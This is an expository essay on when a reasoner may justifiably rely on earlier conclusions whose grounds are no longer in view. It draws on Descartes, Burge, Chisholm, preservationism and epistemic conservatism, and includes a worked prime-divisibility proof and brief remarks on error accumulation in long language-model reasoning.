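# How a reasoner can justify relying on its own earlier conclusions

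## The question and the terms needed to state it

Anyone who reasons for long reuses their own earlier results without deriving them again. A mathematician cites a theorem she proved last year, and an engineer reuses a load figure from an old calculation. A computer program that writes out its reasoning continues from what it wrote a page before. The question of what makes this reliance reasonable, when it is, belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and partly to logic and computer science.

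Suppose a student proves on Monday that if a prime number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. This is a lemma, a minor result she wants to use in a larger proof. When she needs it on Friday, her notebook may contain only the statement, the statement with the word "proved" beside it, or the full proof. From the statement alone, she cannot tell whether it is a theorem or a guess she once meant to test. If it is marked "proved", she can infer that someone, presumably she, found a proof convincing. If she has the full proof, she can check the argument again, though this may take an afternoon.

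If she uses the lemma without going through its derivation again, it is a stored conclusion. Its grounds are the evidence or proof steps on which she first accepted it. Rederiving the lemma means going through the full reasoning again. A quicker test, such as trying the lemma on a few numbers, does not count. The lemma is still a stored conclusion if she has the full proof but does not reread it.

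### Four ways a stored conclusion fails

Her reasoning on Monday may have been faulty, perhaps because she skipped a case. The lemma is true, but she would then be right by luck. Of her three possible records, only the full proof would contain the fault, and she may overlook it on Friday for the same reason she overlooked it on Monday.

The record may have changed in the meantime. Suppose she copied the lemma into a new notebook on Wednesday and dropped the word "prime". The line now says that if a number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. This is false, because 6 divides 4 × 3 = 12 but divides neither 4 nor 3. Human memories can change too, and psychologists have largely stopped thinking of memory as a storehouse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, memory selects, expands and mixes in background information, so what people recall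 often differs from what they first took in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* accepts that memory for events rebuilds its content, but finds little evidence that the rebuilding generally reduces accuracy.

New information can also undermine the grounds. Suppose Monday's proof used a fact about remainders from a set of lecture notes, and on Wednesday the lecturer withdraws it. Epistemologists call such information a defeater, because it removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Even misleading information can be a defeater. In a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosophers Robert Audi and Sven Bernecker, you remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but your friends, as a prank, give you convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. Your belief is true, and you learned it properly and remember it accurately,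 but you no longer have good enough reason to hold it.

Finally, she may apply the lemma to a problem it does not cover. The proof was correct, the notebook is accurate and she has learned nothing that casts doubt on the lemma, but Friday's problem concerns divisibility by 6, which is not prime. Her only mistake is in how she uses the lemma on Friday. Rederiving it would expose a missing "prime" in the notebook and might expose a skipped case in the proof, but she could rederive it correctly and still misapply it.

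### Why always rederiving is impossible

A student who trusted none of her past conclusions and proved everything afresh each time could not have finished Monday's proof. Suppose the proof has 100 lines and line 40 uses line 3. While she writes line 40, she does not have the reasoning behind line 3 in view, so she relies on having done it properly some minutes earlier. She can go back and check it, but by the time she returns to line 40, the check is in the past too. Rechecking every earlier line before writing each new one would require 4,950 rechecks, and at the end of each pass she would still be relying on the checks she made at its start.

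*Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) begins from Descartes's remark that in a long deduction we only remember having reviewed the intermediate links. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, reasoning over time would be impossible if a reasoner had to acquire her support for a step again whenever she used it. Writing the argument down preserves the words of line 3, but someone who reads them still trusts an earlier judgement that line 3 follows from what came before. Only an argument short enough to take in at one glance avoids this reliance, and few useful arguments are that short.

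Refusing all trust in the past would therefore end reasoning as well as memory. This argument shows that anyone who reasons at length must rely on some earlier reasoning, but not that relying on it after four days is as good as relying on it after four minutes. Someone could accept the short reliance and reject the long one, but would then need to explain what the longer gap changes. A longer gap certainly gives the record more chances to change and defeaters more time to arise. It is much harder to say whether losing the original grounds matters in its own right.

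### Justification and entitlement

Justification is whatever makes it reasonable to hold a belief, whether or not the belief is true. A justified belief could be true and still fall short of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a person in a postal uniform and concludes that the mail will come soon. The uniform is a Halloween costume, but the real postal worker happens to be just around the corner, so the belief is reasonable but true only by accident. Similarly, if the student's Monday proof contained a subtle error that any careful person might have missed, but the lemma was true anyway, her belief in it would be justified and true without being knowledge.

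Entitlement is a right to rely on a source that does not require having an argument for the source's reliability. A child who sees a dog may believe that a dog is there without knowing anything about eyesight. This sense of the term is Burge's, and he extends it to memory, reasoning and the word of other people. Entitlement holds only "other things equal", so it can still be defeated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge reserves "justification" for support by reasons and calls the wider notion "warrant". In the more common, wider use of "justification", entitlement is one kind of justification.

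The distinction matters on Friday because the student would need premises to argue that her Monday self was reliable. One premise she might use, that her proofs have usually held up, is itself a stored conclusion, since she knows it from memory.

### Proofs and formal theories

A deductive proof is a sequence of statements in which each one is either an assumption or follows necessarily from earlier statements. If the assumptions are true, the conclusion must be true as well. As the essay *Of Reasoning* points out, one proof cannot be stronger than another, though it can be easier to follow.

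A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences, all specified so exactly that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given text is a proof. Ordinary proofs leave many steps for the reader to fill in, but a proof in a formal theory must include every step. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

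A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory with the single axiom "7 is even", and no other means of proving anything about 7, is consistent but proves a falsehood. Similarly, if the student compares the conclusions in her notebook with one another and finds no contradiction, she has some evidence that they are consistent, but several may still be false.

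### How small errors add up

The rules of a proof are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume argued from this that even mathematical knowledge is only probable in practice. He observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new result at once, and that her confidence grows each time she goes over the proof.

Even a small error rate per step can make a long argument unreliable. If a reasoner gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is 0.99ⁿ. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2020) calculates that this is about 37% for 100 steps, less than 14% for 200 and less than 2% for 400. Reusing an earlier conclusion means counting its steps too. If Monday's lemma took 100 steps and Friday's proof uses it and adds another 100, the relevant chance is the one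 for 200 steps, because an error in the lemma would invalidate the proof.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without an error drops to some level *s*. If each step is correct with probability *p*, that length is roughly ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy the chance falls below one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times as long.

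The 37% is the chance that no step contains a mistake, not the chance that the lemma is true, since a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If the student is sure of her assumptions, her credence in the lemma should be at least as high as her credence that the proof is correct. Other evidence, such as finding that the lemma holds for a few specific numbers, can raise it well above that.

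Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other. Without that assumption, if each of 100 steps is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. A reasoner who gets every step right on 99 days out of 100, and every step wrong on the other day, completes all 100 steps correctly 99% of the time. A reasoner who makes exactly one mistake in every run of 100 steps, at a random place, is also 99% reliable at each step but never gets a whole run right. *Of Reasoning* sets the same upper limit of 99% when it says that a conclusion can have no more evidence than the weakest link in its chain. Reusing stored conclusions also makes errors dependent, because thirty steps that cite the same lemma share any flaw in it.

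Sinha and colleagues assume for simplicity that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant and that the reasoner never corrects itself, but their own experiments on language models depart from these assumptions. In models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, accuracy per step fell as a task went on, and earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long algorithmic and puzzle tasks, found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. For the same average accuracy, this concentration lowers the chance of a run without errors, even if the steps are independent. If 98 steps are perfect and two succeed half the time, the average is still 99%, but the chance of an error-free run is 25% instead of 37%. However, a reasoner who knows which two steps are hard can recheck only those. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research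 on long tasks, calls independent error "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The 37% figure illustrates the risk of long chains but should not be used to predict the outcome of a particular one.

Mathematics is evidence that the error rate per step doesn't by itself predict how reliable a long argument will be. Avigad notes that even a straightforward result about whole numbers can require thousands of inferences when written out in axiomatic set theory. At 1% error per step, nobody could judge such a proof reliably. Since mathematicians do judge some proofs reliably, he concludes that their practice must contain safeguards that are missing when a proof is treated as a bare chain of steps.

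Hume took the worry about error much further. He argued that a reasoner who has estimated how often her reasoning goes wrong should allow for error in that estimate, then for error in the allowance, and so on without end. Each correction lowers her confidence, and Hume thought that no confidence could survive infinitely many reductions. This is mathematically mistaken, since the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, continued forever, converges to about 0.89. The corrections also may not all go downwards, because an estimate of one's own reliability can err in either direction. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican makes the more basic objection that reason does not oblige anyone to keep reassessing in this way. So the regress does not show that a fallible reasoner must end up believing nothing, though the ordinary accumulation of error over steps is still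 a real but limited problem.

### How a language model comes to rely on its own text

A language model is a program trained largely to predict how a text continues. To produce an answer, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, so everything it has written becomes part of its input. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. A result stated early in the chain can serve as a premise many lines later, as line 3 of the student's proof does at line 40.

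A model may also need to rely on a conclusion it reached in an earlier session. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have a very large context and still keep nothing from one session to the next. To carry a result over, the surrounding software has to save it and supply it again later. The software may save the result alone, the result marked as verified, or the result together with the reasoning that led to it.

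## How memory carries an argument from premise to conclusion

The student's lemma has a short proof, which she can try to do in her head. Let *p*, *a* and *b* be positive whole numbers.

1. Suppose that *p* is prime and divides *ab*.
2. Suppose also that *p* does not divide *a*.
3. Because *p* is prime, only 1 and *p* divide it.
4. So 1 is the only positive number that divides both *p* and *a*.
5. So there are whole numbers *x* and *y*, possibly negative, with *px* + *ay* = 1.
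6. Multiplying by *b* gives *pbx* + *aby* = *b*.
7. *p* divides *pbx*.
8. *p* divides *aby*, because it divides *ab*.
9. So *p* divides the sum of the two, which is *b*.
10. So *p* divides *a* or it divides *b*.

At line 8 of her proof, the reasoner needs line 1, and at line 9 she needs line 6. Her justification for using these earlier lines depends on what memory contributes. If it contributes evidence, she needs some reason to think her memory is accurate, and the lemma rests partly on facts about her. If it only keeps the earlier lines available, those lines may be enough, as long as she has no reason to doubt them.

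### Descartes on long deductions

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (1954 translation), Descartes recognised two ways of knowing with certainty. Intuition is a conception so clear that it leaves no room for doubt. Deduction draws a necessary conclusion from other things known with certainty. The student can intuit line 3, but she knows the lemma by deduction, as someone knows that the last link of a long chain is connected to the first. According to Rule III, she only has to have gone through the links in order and to remember that each was joined to the next, so a deduction gets its certainty from memory.

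In Rule XI of the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes calls memory "perishable and weak". Suppose someone has learned how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. He still does not see how A relates to E. Descartes's remedy is to go through the series repeatedly until the mind passes from first to last so quickly that it leaves hardly anything to memory. The person must not skip any step, since a single omission breaks the chain.

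The remedy partly works on the ten-line proof. After a few passes, a reader can grasp lines 6 to 9 as one thought, that *b* is the sum of two multiples of *p*. But line 5 is the conclusion of a longer argument about remainders, and rehearsing these ten lines doesn't help the reader grasp that argument. Gaukroger, in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking took the remedy to mean that deduction has no real role in knowledge, and that a proof merely brings the mind to see its result directly. That reading is hard to reconcile with Rule III, where Descartes says remote conclusions can be known only by deduction.

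In the later *Meditations*, Descartes argued that God exists and is not a deceiver, and scholars disagree about whether this was meant to secure remembered proofs. Champagne argues in *God, Human Memory, and the Certainty of Geometry* that it was, because the certainty of first-person thought covers only what one is thinking at the moment. On this reading, recollections are open to doubt, and an atheist could not really carry out a geometrical proof. Parmar likewise says in *Descartes' Recurring Problem with Circles* that a proposition needs no guarantee while the mind attends to it clearly, but that this attention always lapses eventually.

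This reading offers an answer to the Cartesian circle, an objection that goes back to Descartes's contemporary Antoine Arnauld. In *Doubt, Certainty, and the Cartesian Circle*, Welch (1983) describes Descartes as proving God's existence by relying on clear and distinct perception, which itself seems to need God's guarantee. If only remembered proofs need the guarantee, Descartes can prove God's existence without it, as long as he keeps the whole argument in mind.

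Harry Frankfurt and others have rejected the memory reading. On a rival view, God guarantees the truth of whatever the student once perceived clearly, not the accuracy of her memory. This would help if line 5 might have seemed evident but been false, whereas she would need a guarantee of memory if she might recall line 6 with the wrong sign. On either reading, once she stops thinking through the proof of God's existence, the guarantee becomes another conclusion she has stored in memory.

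### Chisholm's hidden premises

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew a stricter lesson from Descartes's chain. He was concerned with a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience for its support. In *Theory of Knowledge* (1977), quoted in *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, he describes a person who relies on memory during a demonstration as "using as premises contingent propositions about what we happen to remember". A contingent proposition is one that could have been false. Chisholm held that such a person has demonstrative knowledge in a broad sense, but not an a priori demonstration.

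If he is right, line 9 has an unwritten premise, something like "I remember showing that *pbx* + *aby* = *b*". That premise is about the student's past, so to get from it to the equation she must also assume that she did show what she seems to remember showing. Her support for that assumption comes from her experience of her own memory.

*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* defends Chisholm's conclusion on the condition that a belief which is not self-evident is justified only if the believer can call up an argument for it and for each premise, down to self-evident truths. The student can probably do this after ten lines, but she can't after several hundred. She could argue instead, "I seem to remember deducing it, and I would not seem to unless I had", but she does not know these premises a priori. But the essay calls this a pyrrhic victory. If only simple conceptual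 truths and facts about one's present experience and thoughts count as self-evident, the same standard rules out justified belief in any complex mathematical truth, because no proof from what is self-evident shows that memory is reliable.

Chisholm's view also makes a priori status depend on how much a person can hold in mind, so the same proof could give a priori knowledge to a quick reader but not to a slow one. This is odd but not absurd, since "a priori" describes how a person knows something, not what they know.

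### Burge on using memory without citing it

Burge rejects the hidden premises. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, quote the main steps of his argument before attacking it. Burge first defines a warrant as a priori if none of its force comes from particular sense experiences or perceptual beliefs. On this definition, an a priori warrant can be fallible and can depend causally on experience. For example, a diagram may lead someone to understand a theorem without being evidence for it.

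The student needs the equation *pbx* + *aby* = *b* at line 9 of the demonstration. According to Burge, memory supplies the equation itself, not a report that she derived it. Memory also supplies it as something she has accepted, which Burge calls preserving its "judgmental force".

Finally, Burge argues that if every argument that could go wrong through a memory failure needed a premise about memory, all reasoning would need one, because all reasoning takes time. He finds this unacceptable, but Chisholm could accept it for any argument too long to take in at a glance. A better reason to side with Burge is that the extra premise does not remove the reliance on memory. If the student inserts "I remember line 6" before line 9, she has to keep that premise in mind too while she combines it with lines 7 and 8. At some point she must use a remembered line without citing her memory of it.

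Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, compares the permission to use what one remembers to a rule of inference. Conditional proof, for example, lets a reasoner drop at line 10 a supposition made at line 2. This rule governs the argument without being one of its premises, and the permission to use what one remembers could work the same way.

Burge calls memory in this role purely preservative. *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (Malmgren 2006) explains that such a process passes a belief from the earlier self to the later one without changing the kind or strength of its warrant. If the student took line 5 from lecture notes, memory preserves whatever warrant the notes gave her, and the lemma can't be better supported than that.

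*Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) attributes to Burge the claim that the justificatory force of preserved beliefs does not depend on how reliable the preserving process is. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that for Burge every entitlement must come from a reliable competence. These claims can both be true if reliability determines whether the student may use her memory at all but adds nothing to the justification for line 6.

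Christensen and Kornblith question whether there is a deep difference between relying on a process and relying on a premise that the process is reliable. One difference is that a reasoner who relies on the premise must already know that the process is reliable. A student who has never thought about her memory can use line 6, but she has no premise about how well she remembers.

### Memory as evidence about the past

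Memory can also supply evidence. In later work, Burge distinguishes three kinds of memory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Experiential memory is remembering something from one's own point of view, such as how one blew out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party. Substantive content memory is recalling a fact, such as that the United States tried repeatedly to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory keeps a step in an argument, and its warrant, available for later reasoning.

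In *Is Memory Purely Preservative?*, Dokic (2001), by contrast, counts ordinary memory for facts as preservative too, because it passes on information that a person first got by other means. Someone may know that he broke his leg as a child only because his parents told him. If he remembers the incident itself, he also has a reason to think that the information comes from his own past and not from someone's story.

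The student uses evidence of this sort if she argues that line 6 must be right because she remembers checking it twice in the library. Doubt can force her to argue this way. Suppose a flatmate tells her that she was feverish when she worked out lines 1 to 5, and later admits that the story was made up. She may then rely on those lines again, but on Malmgren's account her knowledge is no longer a priori, because it now depends on what she learned about the flatmate.

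### The objection that memory reconstructs

Christensen and Kornblith argue that purely preservative memory, as Burge describes it, fits a false picture of remembering, which they call the Hall of Records. Psychologists have largely abandoned this storehouse view. Background beliefs, many of them empirical, affect a memory at every stage from encoding to retrieval, and a memory often survives because of its inferential connections with them.

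Christensen and Kornblith use an example to argue that the beliefs that sustain a memory may affect its justification. Sophie and Sam each learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and each has forgotten the reasons. Sophie still remembers it only because it fits with other things she learned in an excellent course on Viking society. Sam remembers it only because it fits with what he absorbed from a crackpot book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb but doesn't say whether they arrived before Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. They argue that if the quality of the sustaining beliefs affects whether a remembered belief is justified, then whether they are empirical should affect what kind of justification it has, so a memory sustained by empirical beliefs gives empirical justification.

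The argument depends mostly on the verdict about Sam, which is open to dispute. Suppose the student remembers line 6 only with the help of a rhyme that happens to say something false about Euclid. Nobody would call her belief in the equation unjustified for that reason. Christensen and Kornblith could answer that a rhyme is not an inferential connection, whereas Sam's memory depends on what he thinks follows from what. The disagreement is then about whether a belief that preserves another by fitting with it also helps justify it.

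Burge (1997) clarified and developed his earlier position in reply, in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*. As Malmgren reports, he separates what gives a belief its rational force from what merely makes the belief possible, and he still holds that preservation leaves a warrant's status unaltered. On that division, the beliefs that help keep line 6 in mind cause the student to remember it but are not grounds for it. Christensen and Kornblith had anticipated this answer and thought that Sam's case refuted it, so the division alone won't persuade them. Burge also states that preservative memory can be conscious. Christensen and Kornblith had suggested that preservative memory differs from evidential memory only in how reasoning feels. But if the student can be fully aware of recalling line 6 and still use only the equation, the difference lies in what the argument uses.

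Even if they are right about Sam, the objection may not apply to the ten-line proof. The student probably remembers line 6 because it connects to line 5 and to ordinary algebra, and those beliefs are mathematical. Christensen and Kornblith do not claim that every remembered mathematical belief depends on an empirical one. They say it is an empirical question how many do, and a hard one, because people have little access to how their own memories work.

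### What memory keeps

In *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, Lawlor (2002) agrees with Burge that memory preserves content, but she thinks his view needs an account of how it does so. She proposes a mechanism she calls anaphoric thinking. In language, anaphora is the way a word such as "it" takes its meaning from an earlier expression. Lawlor treats a similar dependence between thoughts as a basic feature of the mind, without supposing that the mind contains pronouns.

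In the proof, the *p* of line 8 has to be the same number as the *p* of line 1. The student's later thought takes its subject from the earlier one, without her checking that the two numbers have the same properties. This would explain how she avoids changing the subject halfway through, which would ruin the argument. It explains less about warrant, because a thought can refer back to a line she got wrong as accurately as to one she got right.

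Matthen denies that memory stores beliefs. He thinks it stores a trace, from which the mind constructs a belief using other information. For example, he once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at Lumière, a Vancouver restaurant. When a friend tells him that someone else now has the job, he comes to believe that Feenie used to be the chef there. He has forgotten nothing, but he now accepts a different sentence. What lasted must be something that can yield either belief, depending on what else he knows. Matthen extends this account to "7 + 5 = 12", where updating means taking into account that an arithmetical sentence always expresses the same proposition.

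Matthen concludes that memory does not preserve the original warrant intact and needs additional premises, though not premises about its own reliability. Rebuilding line 6 from a memory trace need not make the student's proof empirical, because the added premise, that arithmetic does not change with the date, is hardly an empirical finding. Matthen also accepts that a short-term buffer can preserve experience more or less literally, possibly including the grasp of a proof, and he concedes that his thesis may be only a small correction to Burge.

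Line 9 of the proof, that *p* divides *b*, needs careful updating because it holds only under the supposition in line 2. If *p* is 3, *a* is 6 and *b* is 4, then 3 divides the product, 24, but does not divide 4. A student who remembered line 9 but forgot the supposition would believe something false. So the "judgmental force" that Burge wants memory to preserve has to include whether she asserted a line outright or reached it under a supposition. On Matthen's view, she would need that information to rebuild the line correctly.

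### How far the warrant carries

If the proof requires ten independent acts of recall, each 99% reliable, all ten will be accurate about 90% of the time. Burge's claim that memory passes on a warrant at full strength does not determine how confident the student should be once she knows that figure. Burge notes that Descartes thought long deductions more prone to error than intuition.

One could answer that she is entitled to rely on her memory only if other things are equal, and that a high enough known error rate defeats that entitlement. But Matthen takes Burge's principle to allow that a person might be justified in using what she seems to remember even if she thinks memory is unreliable overall. That seems too permissive. A student who learned that she misremembers one line in three should go back and check line 6, however clearly she seems to remember the equation. Neither side says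 how high the error rate must be before she has to check.

The argument from the needs of reasoning also supports relying on an earlier conclusion only over short stretches, as when she uses line 6 at line 9. By Friday she may remember line 10 but have forgotten the nine lines that led to it, and she could still reason perfectly well if she had to prove the lemma again before using it.

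## Whether a belief stays justified after its grounds are forgotten

A student may still believe a lemma when she can no longer say why. Most beliefs end up this way. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2016) gives the example of his belief that there are fainting goats, though he cannot recall how he learned of them. He also cites psychological studies in which people had little memory for the sources of their beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that anyone who tried to store all her evidence would clutter her mind. If beliefs lost their justification when their grounds were forgotten, people would have few justified beliefs about history, geography or their own work.

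### Forgetting good grounds and forgetting bad ones

Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. He illustrated the problem of forgetting with two kinds of case. In both, a person forms a belief on the basis of evidence, forgets the evidence and learns nothing more about the matter. Goldman judged that the belief stays justified if the evidence was good and stays unjustified if it was bad.

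Suppose a classmate wrote down the student's lemma on Monday without proving it, because she wanted to be done with her homework. By Friday she has forgotten this, and she believes the lemma as firmly as the student does. According to a time-slice theory, what a reasoner is justified in believing now depends directly only on her present state, so the past matters only through its present effects. If the two women are now alike in every relevant way, a time-slice theorist must judge them alike. If both are justified, the classmate has gained her justification by forgetting. If neither is, the student has lost hers by forgetting, and almost everyone else has lost justification for some beliefs in the same way. Historical theorists avoid the dilemma because they think a belief's past can directly affect whether it is justified now.

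### Two diners and one tip

The philosopher Thomas Kelly describes a case in which two diners, here called Ruth and Tom, forget their grounds almost immediately. Each wants to leave a 20% tip, so each works out 10% of the bill and doubles it. Ruth's bill is $15.50, so she gets $1.55 and then $3.10. Tom's bill is $13.50, so he should get $1.35 and then $2.70, but he makes a mistake, perhaps by taking 10% to be $1.55, and also arrives at $3.10. Both forget the bill as they reach their answers. Kelly stipulates that they are now psychologically alike in all relevant ways, and he judges that only Ruth is justified in believing that 20% of the bill is $3.10.

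In Kelly's view, Ruth is justified because she started from a justified belief about her bill, reasoned competently and has learned nothing since that casts doubt on the result. Tom's belief has no comparable history, and his present state doesn't make up for that. Since their present states are the same, Kelly concludes that some historical theory must be correct.

By stipulation, nothing in their minds differs now. Their bills differ, so Ruth's belief is true and Tom's is false, but a false belief can still be justified. Their prospects also differ, because if they recalculate from their bills, Ruth will get the same answer and Tom will probably find that he was 40 cents out. Until they check, neither has any sign of which position they are in.

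Kelly does not describe what it is like for them to arrive at $3.10. If the figure seems to them to follow from a calculation they remember as correct, a time-slice theorist can count that impression as evidence and say that both are justified. To rule out this reply, Kelly would have to specify that the figure comes to mind with no sense that they worked it out. But then it is less obvious that Ruth is justified, because someone who finds a number in her head and cannot tell whether it is a result or a guess has good reason to look at the bill.

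### Preservationism and three dilemmas

The best-known historical view is preservationism. As Frise states it, if a person forms a justified belief and retains it in memory until a later time, the belief is prima facie justified at that later time, meaning justified unless the person has a defeater. This supports Ruth's reliance on justified beliefs she had just formed. But because it gives only a sufficient condition for justification, it does not imply that Tom is unjustified. To reach that conclusion, a historical theorist must also claim that an unjustified belief stays unjustified for as long as the person retains it in memory. Frise counts Burge, Goldman and Harman among the defenders of preservationism, and raises three dilemmas for it.

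Suppose Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has forgotten his evidence. At noon today a mental duplicate of Smith comes into existence, with the same beliefs and with apparent memories that are all misleading. If the duplicate's belief is unjustified, two people with identical minds differ in justification, although the duplicate has done nothing wrong. If it is justified, preservationism cannot explain why, because the duplicate has no past. Frise points to Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's simpler theory, on which a disposition to recall something as known is enough for prima facie justification. This theory covers both Smith and the duplicate. A preservationist can fairly reply that the duplicate may be justified for some other reason, but this makes the preservationist's theory more complicated. Frise thinks his other two dilemmas are stronger.

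Brown learned something years ago from a textbook called *United States History* and has forgotten where she learned it. Today she discovers that the book contains mostly falsehoods. If this defeats her justification, someone just like her who learned the same thing from another book, *American History*, would still keep her justification after making the same discovery about *United States History*. Yet neither woman can see that the discovery has anything to do with her belief. If such discoveries defeated justification, people would regularly lose it without noticing, because they so often forget their sources.

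If Brown's justification instead survives, she may keep a belief she based on the book, even though she could not reasonably form that belief from the book today. Forgetting would also protect her beliefs, because the less she remembers about a belief's source, the harder it is for any discovery to count against it.

The student could be in Brown's position. If she has forgotten that her proof used the fact about remainders, hearing the lecturer withdraw it will not make her doubt the lemma. A preservationist who thinks the student has lost her justification must accept that she cannot tell she has lost it. This is uncomfortable but not absurd, since people can be wrong about how well supported their beliefs are.

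In the last dilemma, someone asks Black about a matter on which he has long had a justified belief, but he cannot recall the answer or even feel that it is on the tip of his tongue. If his justification is as strong as it was a moment ago, he is as well justified as a man just like him who recalls the answer vividly. Frise argues that vivid recall supports more confidence than dim recall, so Black, who recalls nothing, would be better justified than someone who recalls the answer dimly.

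If Black's justification drops instead, the best explanation Frise finds is that the failure gives Black reason to doubt that he is disposed to recall the answer. But if justification requires this disposition, Conee and Feldman's theory can explain the drop without mentioning the past.

A preservationist could reply that vivid recall adds to whatever justification memory has preserved. Frise objects that a belief just short of knowledge could then become knowledge merely because someone recalled it. This is less strange than he suggests, because if the student recalls the lemma at once, with the word "prime" in its place, she has some evidence that her memory has not garbled it. However, the reply conflicts with many preservationists' view that memory can preserve justification but never add to it.

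### Holding a belief as a reason to keep it

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, drops the requirement that the belief was justified to begin with. According to epistemic conservatism, if a person believes something, it is prima facie rational for them to keep believing it.

Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believed him. The belief is false and you should not have accepted it, but you have forgotten where it came from. You also believe that there were three Punic Wars, and you have forgotten how you learned that. McGrath argues that from your present perspective, abandoning the belief about Hannibal makes no more sense than abandoning most of what you know about history. You could not explain giving up the first belief while keeping the second. So you are rational to keep both, and by the same reasoning Tom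 is rational to keep his belief about the $3.10.

This advice is sensible for someone who has only her present perspective to go on. A critic could accept it and still say that someone who keeps the belief about Hannibal is merely blameless, not rational. McGrath rejects this criticism, but adds that even blamelessness needs an explanation, which preservationism does not provide.

The main objection to conservatism is that it would justify beliefs that were irrational from the start. Someone at a roulette table sees a run of reds and concludes that black is due. He had no good reason to believe this beforehand, and it is hard to see how forming the belief could give him one. McGrath answers that the gambler still remembers his reasoning and so has the materials to construct a defeater, which is that the reasoning is bad. On this account, a belief is defeated if the believer could construct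 a defeater from what is now in his perspective by a simple use of ordinary human abilities. You could not do this in the Hannibal case, because you have forgotten how you formed the belief. The logician Gottlob Frege could not do it either when he accepted an axiom that leads to a contradiction, because finding the contradiction took Bertrand Russell's brilliance.

Forgetting can therefore still improve a belief's standing. A referee gave McGrath an example in which you have seen your brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman several times and conclude that he is cheating on your sister. If you then take a pill that erases these memories, merely holding the belief starts to count in its favour. McGrath concedes that this is counterintuitive, but points out that you may lose other things by forgetting, such as knowledge.

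He is also willing to restrict conservatism to people who lack information about their earlier evidence. Otherwise, a student who still had her proof might count her belief in the lemma as extra support for the lemma. With this restriction, conservatism applies mainly to beliefs whose grounds the person has forgotten.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remaining problem. When a duplicate like Smith's first comes into existence, he has no earlier beliefs to give him a reason for his present ones. A moment later he does, even if nothing in his mind has changed.

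### Feelings of remembering and track records

Evidentialists hold that what a person may rationally believe depends on the evidence she has now. If she has forgotten her original grounds, the feeling of remembering may itself be evidence. For example, when someone asks how many Punic Wars there were, "three" may come to mind as something you know. If that feeling is evidence, Tom can be as justified as Ruth, provided he has the same feeling about his answer.

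McGrath objects that people often use what they remember without any feeling of remembering it. He imagines his wife showing him a photograph of one of their identical twin sons with mountains in the background. He says at once that it is Thomas, because he took only Thomas to the mountains, but he need not have any experience of remembering the trip. An evidentialist could reply that he is disposed to have that experience if asked. But a person who has forgotten her childhood telephone number may recognise it when someone reads it out, and McGrath, following Goldman, denies that she was rational in believing it was her number before she heard it.

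A known track record is another kind of present evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Feldman and Conee, and to Jennifer Lackey, the argument that someone who knows she is generally careful has support for a belief of uncertain origin. Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive*, objects that any reason she could give for thinking her past beliefs were accurate would make her reasoning circular.

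The objection is strong against a claim about all of one's beliefs, but weaker against a narrow one. The student could choose twenty old lemmas from her notebook and spend a few days proving them again. If she can prove nineteen of them, she has evidence about a lemma she hasn't rechecked, and that evidence doesn't depend on remembering how she first came to accept any of them. She must still trust her reasoning, and her memory over those few days, as she does in any long argument.

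### Dogramaci's practical argument

Dogramaci's example is Joe, a coffee addict who convinced himself that coffee is healthy because he wanted it to be, and has forgotten doing so. If Joe's belief is now rational, forgetting how he formed it has made an irrational belief rational. If it is still irrational, he is stuck, because he has no reason to change his mind and changing it for no reason would also be irrational. Even new evidence may not solve the problem, since his new credence will depend partly on his old one. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and Dogramaci observes that many simply report opposite intuitions.

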